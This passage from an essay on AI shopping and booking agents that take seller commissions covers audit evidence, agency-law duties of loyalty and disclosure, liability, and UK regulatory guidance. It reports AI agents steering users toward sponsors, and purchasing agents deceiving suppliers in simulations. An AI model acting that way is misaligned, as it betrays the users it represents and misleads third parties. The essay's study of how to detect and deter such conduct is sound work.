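These numbers need qualification before they go into a compliance report. Liu selected cases near the point of indifference, where a message could change the decision, so the effect over all bookings would be smaller. The comparison also mixes steering with ordinary persuasion, since a lively message from an agent with no commission might also be more persuasive than a bare list of facts. And because the audit keeps the package the same, it can't detect steering through the choice of package. An outside auditor would need to send the agent many controlled requests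 and, to isolate the commission's effect, run it with and without the commission instructions. Only the operator can easily provide the access needed to change those instructions.

### What agency law adds

Contractual penalties cover only conduct that the contract defines, and few users would think to forbid an agent from showing a favoured seller the best rival offer. The common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, fills such gaps with general duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out how these duties apply, relying mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law.

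The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. In particular, the agent may not:

- take a material benefit from a transaction it carries out for the principal
- support the other side in that transaction
- compete with the principal or help its competitors
- use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or anybody else's.

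A human buyer would break the first rule by secretly taking $10 from the seller of the more expensive vacuum cleaner, and the last by telling that seller the user's limit to please them. The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only if the agent discloses it.

The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want. If the two disagree about whether the agent disclosed enough, the agent has to prove that it did. This helps a user who suspects bias but can't prove it, because the agent has the evidence.

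A duty of loyalty has much the same economic logic as an audit. Kolt cites the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who point out that the law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. The duty likewise saves the principal from supervising every decision, as long as breaches are likely enough to be discovered and the penalties are large enough.

### Why the usual remedies weaken for software

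Kolt argues that three standard ways of controlling an agent work less well when the agent is an AI system. The first is incentive design, but money doesn't motivate software. Developers could try to design software to pursue money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which financial incentives can't fix.

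AI agents are hard to monitor because they act too fast and too often for people to follow, and often do work that their users couldn't evaluate. Other AI systems could monitor them, but may share the same faults. Enforcement is also difficult because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter an AI system, and shutting it down may be expensive for a business that depends on it.

The argument about incentives and enforcement is convincing for the model but much less so for the operator, which a fine can still influence. Kolt also gives evidence that software is in some ways easier to monitor than a person. It can record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with a human travel agent, such as having it advise the same client 143 times with no memory of the previous conversation. Lack of access to an AI agent may therefore be a bigger obstacle to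 monitoring than its speed.

### Who answers for a bad bargain

The software can't owe these duties. Under the Restatement, an agent has to be a person, an organisation or some other entity that can hold rights and obligations. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that agency requires both sides' consent, which current AI agents can't give. Even if Muse could owe these duties, a court couldn't collect damages from it, because it owns nothing.

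Suppose the woman in Chicago discovers that her agent paid $229 for a vacuum cleaner after another shop had offered it the same one for $209. She probably can't recover the $20 from the seller, who did nothing wrong and relied on the permission she gave the agent. Agency law generally makes people bear the foreseeable consequences of acting through an agent, so she has to seek the money from the companies behind the software.

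Gabison and Xian describe two main routes to liability. Product liability applies to defective goods. It is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was careful, and it can reach every company in the supply chain. But it developed for injuries and damaged property, so it fits poorly when someone has paid $20 too much. For services, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think this approach may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous.

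The same law can be used against whoever deploys an agent. If a firm's purchasing agent deceives a supplier, as some models did in the vending-machine simulations, the supplier could accuse the firm of choosing or supervising the agent carelessly. A firm can also be liable for what an agent does within its authority. Firms therefore have a reason to test an agent before using it, even if the agent's lies would save them money.

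Several companies may share responsibility for an overpriced vacuum cleaner, including the model developer, the operator and the marketplace. Kolt suggests asking which of them could have prevented the harm and which can afford to put it right. The operator is well placed to do both because it knows which sellers pay it, controls the agent's instructions, can keep a record of the offers the agent passed over, and has far more money than the user. The developer may know nothing about the commissions. If the operator uses another company's model or sends out subagents, a sensible default is the agency law rule that whoever appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for its conduct.

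An operator's liability should not depend on how closely it controls the agent. In ordinary agency law, a principal is less liable for the wrongs of an agent it controls loosely. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that under such a rule, companies could escape liability by failing to control their AI. A duty that applies to the operator however loosely it controls the agent avoids this problem.

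Even a clear right to $20 is worth little for a single purchase. Gabison and Xian note that legal enforcement is slow and uncertain, and most users will never learn about the $209 offer. A regulator, or anyone else who can look at many purchases at once, has a better chance of noticing a pattern.

### What regulators have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. The guidance is mainly for businesses whose own agents deal with customers, for instance by recommending products or processing refunds. It states that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied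 the agent.

The CMA also published a policy paper on how such agents could change consumer markets. According to *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026), the CMA fears that agents could nudge people towards worse deals that benefit the companies behind the agents, and that personalisation could hide this. At the end of 2025, four UK regulators, including the CMA and the financial regulator, had asked for views on AI agents (TLT, *Agentic AI*). Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* describes the CMA's work so far as research and guidance.

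Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, whether a person or an AI system misled the customer. The audit example gives a rough way to judge whether that is enough. If an operator makes $10 on each of a million steered sales and has a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least $200 million to deter it. The cap allows a fine that large only if the company's turnover is at least $2 billion. Deterring a smaller operator from the same conduct would require closer monitoring.

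General rules in the United States and the EU already cover some of the same problems. The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides cover undisclosed payments for recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids interface designs that materially distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Liu observes that these rules describe the harm but include no test for it, so a company can't easily check whether its own agent complies.

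The closest precedent Liu finds is the EU's best-execution rule for financial trading, which requires a broker to seek the best available result for its client. Liu doubts the rule's methods would work for travel, where no two packages are quite alike. They might work better for a particular model of vacuum cleaner, because an auditor could compare what the agent paid with what other shops were charging that day.

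### Whether the law should require loyalty

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), Owens and Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, call for AI agents to meet the same standard as human ones. An estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest. By the same principle, they argue, an AI agent booking a flight should have to find the cheapest one that meets the user's criteria, whatever the airlines pay.

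Their evidence varies in strength. They cite the flight-booking experiments, in which most models favoured the sponsor, and report that shoppers who use Sparky, Walmart's AI assistant, spend about 35% more than those who don't. That figure doesn't show that Sparky steers anybody, since people planning to buy more may be more likely to ask for help. Sparky also belongs to the store, so it would be stranger to demand loyalty to customers from it than from an agent that claims to represent them.

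The better argument for a legal duty is that the alternatives are weak. Labels did little to stop people from choosing sponsored books, and honest operators that charge a fee can lose customers to free ones that steer. A legal duty would bind every operator, so honest ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. It would also cover methods of steering that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of banned practices can't do.

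Kolt is sympathetic to duties of loyalty but doubts that AI agents should have "single-minded loyalty" to their users. A perfectly loyal agent might join a cartel or treat third parties unfairly if its user would profit. Users' interests can also conflict. If Meta's software represents both the woman and the seller, every dollar it saves her costs the seller a dollar. Human agents can sometimes resolve such conflicts by getting everyone's informed consent, but an operator with millions of users could hardly do that for each transaction. Harm to third parties is the easier problem, because agency law already requires agents to obey only lawful instructions.

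An operator that can't take commissions has to charge users for its service or find the money elsewhere. Some people would rather have a free agent that is slightly biased, but they can make that choice sensibly only if they know how large the bias is.

Another objection is that nobody understands AI models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. Owens and Law reply that, if so, this is an argument against releasing the agents. Their reply goes too far if it means an agent must never make a disloyal choice, since no human agent meets that standard either. But the objection is weak for commissions, because an operator knows which sellers pay it, decides whether to mention them in the agent's instructions, and can test whether removing the payments changes the recommendations. The operator has a much better excuse when a bias arose in training without anyone's knowledge.

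This suggests treating the two cases differently. For payments from sellers, the law could presume disloyalty unless the operator proves that the payments didn't affect the user's purchase, an approach that Kolt adapts from proposals in privacy law. For biases of unknown origin, the law could require reasonable care, including regular testing and prompt correction. Either rule would need records of the offers that the agent considered and rejected, because a court would otherwise have little more evidence than the user's receipt.
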